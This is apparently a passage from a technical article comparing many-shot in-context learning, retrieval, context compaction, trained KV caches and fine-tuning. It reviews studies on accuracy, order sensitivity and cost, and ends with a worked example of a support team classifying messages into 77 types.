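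The method fails when the recitation leaves out something important, because the second prompt has no other source for it. Du and colleagues found that such omissions made the open models do worse on RULER with the method than without it. The method also suits only questions that depend on little evidence. If a question requires counting or comparing entries throughout a long document, the model would have to recite most of the document, and the second prompt would be almost as long as the first.

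## Whether hundreds of demonstrations remove the sensitivity

Unlike filler, demonstrations can add information about the task as they lengthen the prompt, and in a large set the choice and position of any single example may matter less. This is largely true in classification, where models are much more accurate with a thousand random demonstrations than with ten, and reordering the demonstrations changes far fewer answers. But sorting them by label can still greatly reduce accuracy, and the benefits are less reliable in tasks that require reasoning.

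### From ten demonstrations to two thousand

In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues tested five open models with about 7 billion weights: three versions of Llama 2 with windows of up to 80,000 tokens, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used five classification datasets and SAMSum, the set of chats with summaries. For each dataset, they shuffled the training data ten times, took the first n examples of each shuffle as demonstrations, and tested the model on 250 questions. For classification, they restricted the model's output to valid labels.

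Going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised the classification accuracy of the 80,000-token version of Llama 2 by an average of 36.8 percentage points. The table shows its accuracy with the largest sets, which had 1,750 demonstrations for Banking-77 and 2,000 for the other datasets. BM25, a standard search method that compares the words in two texts, selected the similar demonstrations separately for each question.

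| Dataset | Labels | Random demonstrations | Similar demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (types of question) | 6 | 90.0% | 92.7% |
| TREC-fine (the same, in more detail) | 50 | 77.2% | 81.4% |
| NLU (requests to an assistant) | 68 | 86.9% | 89.5% |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 88.0% | 93.0% |
| Clinic-150 (requests on many subjects) | 151 | 89.3% | 93.8% |

The gain is so large partly because ten demonstrations cover few of the labels. If L labels are equally common, the chance that k random demonstrations include no example of the right one is

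(1 − 1/L)ᵏ

With ten demonstrations, this is 16% for six labels and 94% for 151. With 1,000 demonstrations and 151 labels, it is about 0.1%.

Tasks with more labels tended to need more demonstrations. The same Llama model reached 95% of its best accuracy with 75 demonstrations on TREC and 1,000 on Clinic-150. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) had five small open models judge whether one sentence follows from another, a task with only two or three labels. A few representative examples worked as well as larger sets, or better.

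Bertsch and colleagues also gave between 50 and 3,000 demonstrations from Clinic-150 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, two of the strongest models of 2024. Accuracy levelled off early. The models could answer with any text, and they kept giving fewer invalid labels after accuracy had stopped rising. This was a single run on an easy task, so it doesn't show how soon strong models level off on harder ones.

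### Order, selection and sorting by label

Bertsch and colleagues measured order sensitivity by reshuffling the same demonstrations and counting how many predictions changed. In every dataset, shuffling 1,000 demonstrations changed fewer than half as many predictions as shuffling ten. One likely reason is that a large random set looks much the same in any random order. With 1,000 demonstrations and 77 labels, each label has about 13 examples spread through the prompt, and the last few demonstrations nearly always show a mix of labels.

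Sorting the demonstrations by label removes this mix. With 1,169 demonstrations from Clinic-150, sorting lowered the accuracy of the 32,000-token Llama 2 by 25.7 points. It made little difference to small sets, in which few labels appear more than once. The researchers conclude that a demonstration needs examples with other labels nearby. Recency bias could also contribute, because a sorted prompt ends with a run of a single label. The experiment does not separate the two explanations, but both are reasons to shuffle a training file before pasting it into a prompt.

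Training on long prompts may not remove recency bias. Gao and Gao expected it to strengthen the attention heads that counteract this bias. They trained one copy of Qwen3 4B on prompts with many demonstrations and another on prompts with few. After 400 steps, disabling these heads had about the same effect in both copies, so the longer prompts had not made them stronger.

Choosing similar demonstrations also matters less in large sets. On Banking-77, the advantage of BM25 over random selection fell from 51.5 points with one demonstration to 4.9 with 1,500. The first figure is so high partly because one random demonstration rarely has the right label. The remaining advantage is still useful, since with 1,750 demonstrations, 12% of answers were wrong with random selection, compared with 7% with BM25.

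In *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2024) found even less benefit from careful selection. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B on 18 datasets covering translation, summarization, reasoning and classification. They compared random selection with four alternatives: similar examples, varied examples, only hard examples, and examples arranged from easy to hard. The alternatives were significantly better in only 18 of 216 comparisons. Placing the most similar examples first or last made no clear difference to average scores, though individual answers may still have changed. The main comparison used only 64 demonstrations, so the size of the set cannot be the whole explanation. Stronger models probably depend less on the choice of examples.

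### Looking up examples or learning a rule

A model could use a thousand demonstrations by inferring a general rule from all of them, or by finding the few that resemble the query and copying their labels. To test which happens, Bertsch and colleagues divided 500 Banking-77 demonstrations into ten blocks of 50 and limited which blocks each demonstration could attend to. The query could still attend to all 500.

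| What each demonstration could attend to | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All earlier demonstrations | 80.0% |
| Its own block | 18.7% |
| Its own block and the one before | 51.2% |
| Its own block and the first block | 62.2% |
| Its own block, the one before and the first | 75.1% |
| Its own block, the two before and the first | 77.5% |

The last arrangement removes most of the long-range connections between demonstrations but lowers performance by only 2.5 points. The loss should have been larger if the model had to build up a rule while reading the whole set. The researchers conclude that long prompts help mainly by giving the model more examples to look up when it processes the query. The first block matters, probably because it serves as an attention sink.

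The restriction is only partial, because a demonstration in the last arrangement can still attend to as many as 199 others, or 40% of the set. Accuracy was close to zero with blocks of fewer than ten demonstrations, so demonstrations need some context from one another. The query can also combine information from all the demonstrations, so the model could still form a rule at that stage.

Zou and colleagues tested the lookup explanation more directly. For each query, they removed either the 10% of demonstrations most similar to it or the 10% least similar, and compared the scores at seven prompt lengths:

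sample learning ratio = average of (score without the least similar / score without the most similar)

A ratio above 1 means the similar examples matter more. The ratio was well above 1 for most classification tasks and close to 1 for mathematics, summarization and most reasoning tasks. On Banking-77 and Clinic-150, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B did nearly as well with only the most similar 10% of examples as with the full set, especially in long prompts.

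Removing similar examples can also remove every example of the right label, so Zou and colleagues also tried replacing the similar examples with dissimilar ones that had the same labels. The effect was smaller, but classification still depended more on similar examples than the other tasks did. Together with the attention experiment, this is good evidence that these models mostly classify by looking up similar examples.

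### Tasks that need more than a similar example

A model that ignores its demonstrations would get a ratio of 1, so a ratio close to 1 does not prove that a model learns from all of them. Zou and colleagues therefore compared adding new demonstrations with repeating existing ones. New demonstrations helped Llama 3.1 70B in mathematics and summarization, for example, but not in sorting words or answering school science questions.

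Their benchmark, ManyICLBench, has five tasks that models can solve by lookup and 11 that they cannot. The table gives average scores for the lookup tasks and for nine of the other 11, in which new demonstrations were more useful than copies. The scores combine several measures on a scale up to 100.

| Model | Lookup, 1K | Lookup, 16K | Lookup, 64K | Lookup, 128K | Others, 1K | Others, 16K | Others, 64K | Others, 128K |
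|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo, 12 billion weights | 33.4 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 61.7 | 33.9 | 28.2 | 26.3 | 23.2 |
| Mistral Large, 123 billion | 49.2 | 77.1 | 77.8 | 61.9 | 57.1 | 56.4 | 43.0 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 38.8 | 73.1 | 78.5 | 65.6 | 45.5 | 49.6 | 47.7 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2, 72 billion | 36.4 | 73.4 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 47.4 | 50.8 | 48.2 | 48.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.4 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 72.4 | 58.3 | 65.1 | 62.4 | 63.6 |

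Lookup scores rose steeply up to 16,000 tokens and mostly held steady up to 64,000. In the other tasks, longer prompts raised scores little and sometimes lowered them severely. At 16,000 tokens, four of the 12 models scored more than 2 points lower on the nine tasks in the table than at 1,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, ten of the 12 scored lower than at 1,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 70B often repeated itself in its mathematical reasoning at that length. All these models are from 2024, and newer ones may not fail in the same way.

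A similar pattern appears when the model has to work out an unknown rule. *MIR-Bench* (Yan, Ling and colleagues, 2025) gave 15 models between 4 and 2,048 input-output examples of a hidden function and asked for the output for a new input. Most models stopped improving by 256 examples, including the early reasoning model o1-mini, which was one of the two best. On 300 functions chosen because they should require many examples, GPT-4o scored 51.8% with 16 examples, 56.7% with both 64 and 256, and 55.2% with 1,024.

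Large sets make some errors in the demonstrations nearly harmless. Yan and colleagues found that with 64 examples, performance fell only slightly when fewer than one in eight had a wrong output. Baek and colleagues found that models generally tolerated errors in up to a quarter of the demonstrations. With more errors, performance fell, most of all in translation into languages such as Bemba, where the models presumably knew less and relied more on the demonstrations.

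Agarwal and colleagues reported broader gains in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), which, according to Bertsch and colleagues, found that Gemini 1.5 improved in both classification and text generation. Zou and colleagues add that Gemini 1.5 Pro improved steadily in translation involving Kurdish and Tamil, whereas their own models showed no clear trend in translation, perhaps because of differences in size and language ability. *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (2024) found that more examples steadily improved dialogue classification and answers to questions about dates in the Gemini 1.5 family, but did not help with tracking objects as people swap them.

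### Worked solutions and reasoning models

In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 128 demonstrations, each with a worked solution as well as an answer. Models without a separate reasoning stage, even Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, often got worse at mathematics as the number of demonstrations grew. Reasoning models generally improved. Qwen3 14B went from 66.2% on geometry problems with 16 demonstrations to 73.1% with 128, while writing 24% less reasoning. With its reasoning switched off, it scored 65.8% with 128 demonstrations.

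In geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories, the most similar demonstrations led to worse results than the least similar ones or an unselected set. The researchers attribute this to the fact that two problems can look alike but need different methods.

They conclude that reasoning models learn procedures from the worked solutions. To test this, they kept every question and answer but replaced each solution with a copy of the first.

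| Model and solutions | 16 demonstrations | 128 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, correct solutions | 57.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, the same solution throughout | 57.6% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 14B, correct solutions | 66.2% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3 14B, the same solution throughout | 67.0% | 70.6% |

With 128 demonstrations, the correct solutions did only 1.2 and 2.5 points better than the mismatched ones, which could be due to chance. When nearly all the solutions belonged to a different problem, the smaller model still kept most of its improvement, and the larger one about half. Much of the benefit must therefore have come from something other than the correct solutions, such as the questions, the answers or the format.

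In the same study, the order of demonstrations mattered more as worked solutions were added. Across five random orders, the standard deviation of accuracy grew with the number of demonstrations in reasoning tasks but stayed low in classification. Five orders give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but the trend reappeared with another sample of demonstrations.

Chung and colleagues suggest that abrupt changes between one solution and the next cause the problem. A separate model turns each demonstration into a vector e, so that an ordering becomes a path through a space. At each demonstration, the path turns by the angle

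θᵢ = angle between (eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁) and (eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ)

and a smooth order has a small total. On three kinds of mathematics problem, orders with less turning tended to give higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.55. The researchers then arranged the same demonstrations in a smooth and an abrupt order. The table gives the advantage of the smooth order in percentage points.

| Model and task | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
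|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, number theory | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2, geometry | 7.7 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 14B, number theory | 6.1 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 14B, geometry | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 2.5 |

The smooth order always did better, so order still matters for these reasoning models. But its advantage did not grow consistently with the number of demonstrations, and in two of the four rows it shrank considerably. The gain over the original order also depends on which model computes the vectors. With 64 geometry demonstrations, smoothing raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 75.4% to 80.8% when one model computed the vectors and to 76.8% when another did.

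### Why more text can help or hurt

The experiments in the previous section showed that length alone can lower accuracy, while Bertsch and colleagues found that prompts of tens of thousands of tokens raised it. These results are compatible because useful demonstrations add information as well as length. The net effect depends on how much the model still has to learn from the demonstrations and how well it handles the longer prompt.

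Repeated demonstrations help to separate the two effects, because a copy makes the prompt longer without adding information. Yan and colleagues started with 16 examples of a hidden function and lengthened the prompt with either new examples or copies of the original ones. The advantage of new examples over copies grew at first, which shows that most of the models used the extra information. It shrank beyond 512 examples, which the researchers attribute to distraction from having too much information to combine.

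Baek and colleagues used every available demonstration and then repeated them to fill the context window. Performance generally started to fall once the prompt took up more than a quarter of the window, which is about 500,000 tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro and its two-million-token window. The decline was especially large in a news summarization task and in reasoning about dates and moving objects.

Classification with many labels therefore gains from long prompts because each new demonstration may be the first close match for some query. With two or three labels, a few demonstrations may already provide most of the useful information. In mathematics, another worked solution may add little to what a strong model can already do, so even a small drop in performance from the longer prompt can cancel the benefit. Instead of filling the context window by default, a developer can find the best number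 of demonstrations for a task by testing several on held-out questions.

### The comparison with weight tuning

A developer with thousands of labelled examples could also use them to train the model. Bertsch and colleagues compared this with in-context learning on the classification datasets by training Llama 2 7B on varying numbers of examples, with either full fine-tuning or LoRA.

With few examples, prompting generally did better than LoRA. On most datasets, LoRA did not overtake long prompts even with more examples. Full fine-tuning gave the highest accuracy on most datasets, but only with far more examples than fit into the prompt. On Clinic-150, which has the most labels, neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning beat prompting with the same number of examples.

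The comparison favours tuning in one respect. The researchers measured accuracy on the test questions after each of 30 passes through the training data and reported the best result, which a developer could not do with new questions. Prompting did well despite tuning's advantage.

Other choices may have hurt the tuned model's performance. The researchers searched for good LoRA settings only on Banking-77 and used them for every dataset. They also gave the tuned model a new output layer with one output per label, initialised from the first token of each label's name. Prompted models could use the full name, which may especially help when there are many labels and few examples of each.

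A tuned model needs less computation per answer than a prompted one, even where prompting is more accurate. Bertsch and colleagues therefore suggest that tuning on 4,096 examples may be preferable to prompting with 1,000 if that computation is a major concern.

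## Choosing between prompting, retrieval, summaries and training

A developer whose material is too long for a short prompt can fill the context window or tune the weights. Other options are to use a search system to pick the relevant text for each query, replace old text with summaries, or train a small cache to stand in for a long document. The table lists what each option needs, what it adds to the cost of a query and how it tends to fail.

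| Option | What it needs | Added cost per query | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | A description of the task | A few hundred tokens | Rewording changes some answers |
| A few demonstrations | A handful of labelled examples | Up to a few thousand tokens | Answers depend on the choice and order of examples |
| Many demonstrations | Hundreds to thousands of labelled examples | Up to a full context window, mostly at the cached price | Accuracy can fall with length, especially in reasoning tasks |
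| Retrieval-augmented generation | Documents and a search system | The retrieved passages, at the price of new input | The search misses a passage, or returns a fragment or a distractor |
| Compaction | A long history to summarise | Writing the summaries, then a shorter prompt | The summary omits a detail that matters later |
| Trained cache | Access to the model's internals and a training run per document | A short cache | It loses dense detail and disturbs unrelated answers |
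| Weight tuning | Training examples and a way to train the model | Little beyond the query | It may not carry over to new kinds of question, and changes require retraining |

Retrieval and summarisation help with context-length limits but leave the model as sensitive to wording as before. They also add some variation, because different queries retrieve different passages and a model may summarise the same history differently each time. Training can address both problems, since it can cover several phrasings and frees space in the context window, but most of its cost comes before the first query.

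### Retrieving only the relevant text

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system divides documents into passages, ranks them against the query and puts the best matches into the prompt. Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), in *Cartridges at Scale*, tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 20 fictional patient records of about 11,700 tokens each. The model answered 87.4% of the questions correctly when it had only the right patient's record and 65.5% when it had ten patients' records at once. It reached 75.4% with ten retrieved passages of about 1,000 tokens each.

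Retrieval therefore recovered almost half of the accuracy lost to the extra records. Missed records account for little of the remaining 12-point gap, because the search found the right record for at least 95% of questions. Most of the gap probably comes from showing the model fragments of a record alongside passages about other patients. On IBM's technical support notes, which average only 1,500 tokens, retrieval scored 73.2%, close to the 74.7% the model reached when given the right note. Retrieval seems to work best when one passage contains the whole answer. It is a poor fit for questions that require counting or comparing across a whole collection.

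Retrieval also reduces cost by less than it reduces the number of tokens. The passages differ from query to query, so the provider charges for them as new input. On Claude Fable 5.2, new input costs 40 times as much as cached input. Ten passages totaling 9,860 tokens cost 7.9 cents, while 274,000 cached tokens cost 5.5 cents. At these prices, retrieval is cheaper only if it selects less than a fortieth of the text. It can still be worth using for its accuracy, and a collection too large for the context window requires some way to select text regardless of cost.

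### Nvidia's tests of short contexts

In the Nvidia study *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents need their full history. The agents issued one computer command at a time. In the baseline, every command and its result stayed in the prompt. In the compaction runs, the model wrote a summary whenever the conversation reached a threshold, such as 12,000 tokens with a hard limit of 16,000. The software then started a new conversation containing the original task and the summary.

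The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol on six sets of tasks, including software repair, customer service and research in Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in two of the sets, with the hard limit in tokens at the top. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems. FRAMES has 824 questions that each require facts from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles.

| Test and model | Full history | 48,000 | 32,000 | 24,000 | 16,000 |
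|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.0 | 73.6 | 72.0 | 74.8 | 68.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT 5.6 Sol | 84.4 | 88.8 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 84.6 |
| FRAMES, Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.0 | 79.7 | 79.4 | 77.3 | 79.6 |
| FRAMES, GPT 5.6 Sol | 90.2 | 88.7 | 88.0 | 86.9 | 87.1 |

Compaction changed the score by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points across all six sets. Even summarising after every action hardly affected Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified (70.2%) and lowered GPT 5.6 Sol's score by 2 points.

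However, most of these tasks were not very long. On SWE-bench Verified, half of GPT 5.6 Sol's full histories had 18,000 tokens or fewer. With the 48,000-token limit, at least half of its runs never produced a summary, so chance may account for part of the 4.4-point gain. FRAMES gives the clearest evidence that summarising can reduce accuracy, which fell in all eight settings. Models seem to get slightly worse at combining evidence from several articles when they have to summarise along the way.

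Weaker models can fail badly when a tight context limit makes them rely on summaries. Qwen 3 Coder Next solved 53.0% of SWE-bench Verified with its full history, 40.4% with a 32,000-token limit and 3.6% with a 16,000-token limit. Its long outputs left too little room for progress between summaries. All five open models tested lost accuracy on this benchmark at the tightest limit.

Belcak and colleagues compared putting a long document into the prompt with storing it in files, which an agent searched by keyword and read in short sections. On AA-LCR, whose questions come with about 100,000 tokens of documents, accuracy rose from 65% to 84% for Opus 4.5 and from 82% to 83% for GPT 5.6 Sol when they used the files with the 16,000-token limit. Some of the gain may come from more reasoning, because the models wrote about 3,000 tokens per question when using the files and fewer than 500 when the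 whole text was in the prompt. On LongBench v2, where they wrote nearly as much with the whole text in the prompt as with the files, accuracy changed by only −0.4 and +1.8 points.

The largest gains are less informative. Keyword search raised Opus 4.5's score on RULER from 62.5% to 95.7%. But the prompts had 256,000 or 500,000 tokens and the model's context window holds 200,000, so the baseline could not have read all of the text.

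### Who saves money on a short context

Belcak and colleagues measured how many tokens per second three open models could generate on H100 chips, with requests of mixed lengths up to a set maximum. Raising the maximum from 16,000 to 256,000 tokens multiplied the GPU time per generated token by 3.6 for GLM 5.2, 5.6 for Kimi K2.6 and 7 for Qwen 3 Coder Next. These figures exclude the time spent processing the prompt. The increase also depends on the model's design and would probably be smaller for a model with sparse attention, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

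A company that runs its own model can benefit from this directly, but customers of a commercial service often cannot, because the listed price per token is usually the same at 16,000 tokens as at 200,000. The researchers' estimate that compaction made the long agent tasks 2.2 to 8.8 times cheaper assumes hypothetical prices, with each token costing a fifth as much at a length of 16,000 tokens as at the full length.

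At list prices, compaction made GPT 5.6 Sol more expensive in 21 of the 22 settings. On SWE-bench Verified, the bill rose from $168 to $203 with the tightest limit. The shorter history saved $22 on cached input, but output cost $44 more and new input cost $13 more. Compaction made Opus 4.5 cheaper in 15 of 22 settings, partly because its full histories were longer.

Keyword search usually saved money at list prices. On AA-LCR, it cut the bill from $52.00 to $26.50 for Opus 4.5 and from $37.60 to $11.60 for GPT 5.6 Sol. The baseline bill included every document at full price, so the saving would be smaller if many questions shared the same cached text.

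### Details that matter only later

A summary has to leave something out, and its writer does not know what later steps will need. Belcak and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that records coin tosses. A thousand tosses have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible outcomes, so a summary of fewer than 1,000 bits must describe some different sequences identically. If the agent later needs the result of a particular toss, the summary may not contain it.

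The researchers describe the same problem in ordinary coding sessions, where a summary drops a preference that the user stated earlier. Their tests mostly involve agents working alone on a fixed task, so they provide little evidence about sessions in which a person keeps changing the request. The best argument for keeping the full context is that a more specific question can still bring out a detail the model overlooked in a long prompt, which is impossible once a summary has removed that detail from the prompt.

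Good summaries reduce the risk. Belcak and colleagues found that the best ones focused on the remaining work rather than on what had happened. They repeated the original task almost word for word, stated the current plan and next steps, and listed any files or facts those steps required, as well as the conditions for finishing.

Software can also save the original messages outside the prompt. In *ACM* (2026), each summary has a number, and the agent can use a tool to look up the messages it summarises. This keeps the coin tosses available, but the agent still has to detect when a summary leaves out information it needs.

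Old text left in the context can also make an agent less accurate, which favours compaction. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) tested an agent that fills in expense reports. The agent fully itemised 71.0% of the reports with its complete history, 79.0% with only the last five tool results, and 91.6% with those results and a short summary of earlier progress. The complete history contained outdated snapshots of the forms, which the agent treated as current.

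### What carries over from a prompt and from training

The choice between prompting and training also depends on how well the model applies what it has learned to new questions. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts either in its prompt or through finetuning. In one test, the sentences named a fictional celebrity and then described them, for example as the director of a certain film. The questions gave the description and asked for the name. The model answered almost all of them correctly with the facts in its prompt and almost none after finetuning.

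After tuning, the model scored below the 25% expected from guessing between one right name and three wrong ones. It always preferred names that had come after a description in its training data, whatever the question, so the test measures a bias towards certain names as well as a failure to reverse a fact. The advantage of prompting was smaller in a similar test with made-up words. Prompting helped very little for categories about which the model knew only one fact.

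As a remedy, Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training data in its prompt and write rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, which they added to the training set. Tuning on the larger set matched prompting on the celebrity questions and beat it on many of the other tests. The main limitation is that they tested a single model, now two years old, mostly on nonsense words.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, found an advantage for tuning in a different kind of task. They gave 18 open models up to 1,024 strings of symbols from an artificial grammar and tested whether each model assigned higher probability to new valid strings than to invalid ones. Tuning did better than prompting on strings from the same grammar, and the two did equally well on other grammars. Prompting results also varied more between models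 and changed with the symbols used to write the strings, which is another form of prompt sensitivity.

These findings are compatible because the celebrity test requires a model to use a fact in a new direction, while the grammar test requires it to recognise more of what it has already seen. Sorting customer messages is closer to the grammar test, so tuning is a natural candidate for that task. An assistant that must answer unforeseen questions about a company's rules is closer to the celebrity test, so the rules may be more useful in its prompt.

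*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) shows theoretically, under certain assumptions, that if all the examples fit into the context window, tuning on them can add at most what the model fails to extract from them when they are in its prompt. If tuning clearly beats prompting with the same examples, this therefore suggests that the model is using its prompt poorly.

### Moving a context into weights or a cache

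Context distillation trains a model to behave as if a certain text were in its prompt. The original model with the text acts as the teacher, and a copy without the text is the student. Training reduces

loss = Σ KL( teacher's next-token probabilities ‖ student's next-token probabilities )

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reverses the order of the two distributions and compares them on text the student itself writes, so the student learns from situations it will actually get into. After training, the developer can drop the text from the prompt.

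Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, used distillation to train a KV cache instead of the model's weights. A cartridge is a trained soft prefix at every layer, initialised from the cache of a document's first few tokens. When they trained it on the document's raw text, the model could reproduce the document but handled other requests badly. They therefore had the model write questions and answers about short sections of the document, and trained the cartridge to match how the model behaves when the section is in its prompt.

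On average, these cartridges performed as well as the full document while using 38.6 times less memory. They can also cover documents longer than the context window. A Llama model with 8 billion weights and a 128,000-token window could use a cartridge of a 484,000-token language textbook.

Later studies found three weaknesses. One is that cartridges interfere with unrelated questions. *Cartridges++* (Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) showed that cartridges lowered general knowledge scores and instruction following more than the full document did. Eyuboglu and colleagues had seen general knowledge scores fall only from 54.7% to 54.3% as the cartridge grew, while LoRA's fell to 45.3%. But their baseline was a small cartridge rather than a model without one, so they could have missed most of the interference. Using general instructions for 5% of the training largely fixed the problem, as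 did a filter that loads the cartridge only for relevant questions.

Cartridges can also interfere with each other. Eyuboglu and colleagues successfully combined pairs of separately trained cartridges, but when Hardalov and colleagues loaded 20 at once, one per patient, accuracy was 26.0%, below the 37.5% the model reached without any records. Training the cartridges together raised accuracy to 77.8%.

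How much a document can be shortened depends on its content. Scores on the IBM support notes stayed the same at a hundredth of the original length. On financial reports full of tables, accuracy fell from 66.8% to 62.7% at half the length and to 23.0% at a hundredth.

Cartridges also work with retrieval. In the patient test, loading the cartridges for the retrieved records gave 75.4%, the same as using retrieved text, but took 2,673 tokens instead of 9,860.

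Training takes the most compute, about half an hour on eight H100s for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (Zweiger, Fu and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this by keeping a small subset of the document's keys and calculating new values that reproduce the original attention outputs as closely as possible. This is a least-squares problem, so it can be solved directly. On some datasets, the method shrank the cache 50-fold in seconds with little loss of quality. *Latent Compaction with Test-Time Training* (2026) fits attention first and then trains the cache. Most customers of closed models can't use these caches or other soft prefixes.

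### The break-even point

Whether training saves money depends on the number of queries. Suppose every query reuses P prompt tokens at a cached price of c per token. Training costs F and makes that part of the prompt unnecessary, but serving the trained model costs an extra d per query. After N queries, the two options cost the same if

N × P × c = F + N × d

so training pays for itself after

N = F / (Pc − d)

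queries. If d is larger than Pc, it never does.

Including the 274,000 tokens of Banking-77 demonstrations in each prompt costs 13.7 cents per query at $0.50 per million cached tokens, the price for Opus 4.5 in September 2026. If training costs $100 and adds no serving cost, it pays off after 730 queries. At the current Claude Fable 5.2 price of $0.20 per million, it pays off after 1,825 queries, or 2,874 if serving the trained model costs an extra 2 cents per query.

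If queries are so infrequent that the cache expires between them, the prompt costs $2.19 each time because it is billed as new input, and training pays off after only 46 queries.

The formula assumes that the trained model is as accurate as the prompted one. F should also include the cost of preparing the data, testing the model and retraining it when the task changes. Training a cartridge takes four H100-hours, which cost about $15 at the rate Belcak and colleagues used, so staff time will often be the larger part of F. P should be the length of the shortest prompt that works well.

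### A support team with 77 request types

Suppose a support team wants to sort incoming messages into 77 types and has 10,000 labelled messages, about as many as Banking-77. The team can set aside 1,000 to compare methods and another 1,000 for a single final test, leaving 8,000 as examples. Two employees should also independently relabel a few hundred messages. If they agree on only 94% of them, a 97% accuracy target makes little sense.

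The team can then try the options in this order. The costs are based on Claude Fable 5.2's prices, and assume 27.4 tokens per example and steady traffic that keeps the cache active. They exclude the new message and the model's output.

| Step | Contents of the prompt | Input cost per 1,000 messages | Reason to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Names and short definitions of all 77 types, about 2,000 tokens | $0.40 | Accuracy is below the target, or the label often changes with the phrasing |
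| 2 | The same, plus one example per type | $0.80 | The model still confuses similar types |
| 3 | The definitions and the 50 most similar labelled messages | $11 | The search often finds no example of the right type |
| 4 | The definitions and all 8,000 examples, shuffled | $44 | Accuracy stops rising below the target |
| 5 | A short instruction for a tuned model | Depends on the training cost | |

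The team tries similar examples before the full set because they cost less to run and because selecting examples still helped Llama 2 on Banking-77 with more than a thousand demonstrations. If the model makes mistakes in step 3 even when the right type is among the 50 examples, adding thousands more is unlikely to help, and the team can go straight to tuning. Compaction isn't useful here because each message is independent of the others. Document retrieval becomes useful if the system must also answer the messages using help pages.

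At each step, the team should run the 1,000 comparison messages under at least five phrasings, which could reword the instruction, reverse the list of types, change the separator or reorder the examples. It should also run one unchanged prompt twice to show how much the results vary by chance. The team should record the average accuracy, the lowest accuracy and the share of messages that get the same label every time. In step 4, it should also test sets of 500, 2,000 and 8,000 examples on the same messages and keep the smallest set that does as well as the largest.

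Small differences in accuracy may be due to chance. Let a be the number of messages that only the new method gets right, and b the number that only the old one gets right. A rough test treats the difference as real if

|a − b| > 2√(a + b)

If the new method corrects 45 errors and introduces 25, the difference of 20 is above the threshold of 16.7, so the improvement is probably real. If it corrects 30 and introduces 20, the difference of 10 is below the threshold of 14.1, so the team should keep the cheaper method.

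For step 5, the team should train on the 8,000 examples in several phrasings and compare the result with the best prompt. The test should include recent messages and some that belong to none of the 77 types, because a tuned model may do well only on messages like those it was trained on. The team could also keep examples similar to each message in the tuned model's prompt. *Contrast Matters* (2026) reports that models trained only with similar examples copy their labels and do worse on messages without a close match, while models trained only with random examples gain little from similar ones. Mixing the two during training avoided both problems.

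If the tuned model is no more accurate or consistent, only a lower cost can justify it. Compared with using the prompt in step 3, training that costs $100 pays for itself after about 8,800 messages, or nine days at 1,000 messages a day. If staff time brings the cost to $5,000, it takes about 440 days, and the request types may well change before then. With Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, the same prompt costs about 16 cents per 1,000 messages, so recovering even $100 of training costs would take more than 600,000 messages.
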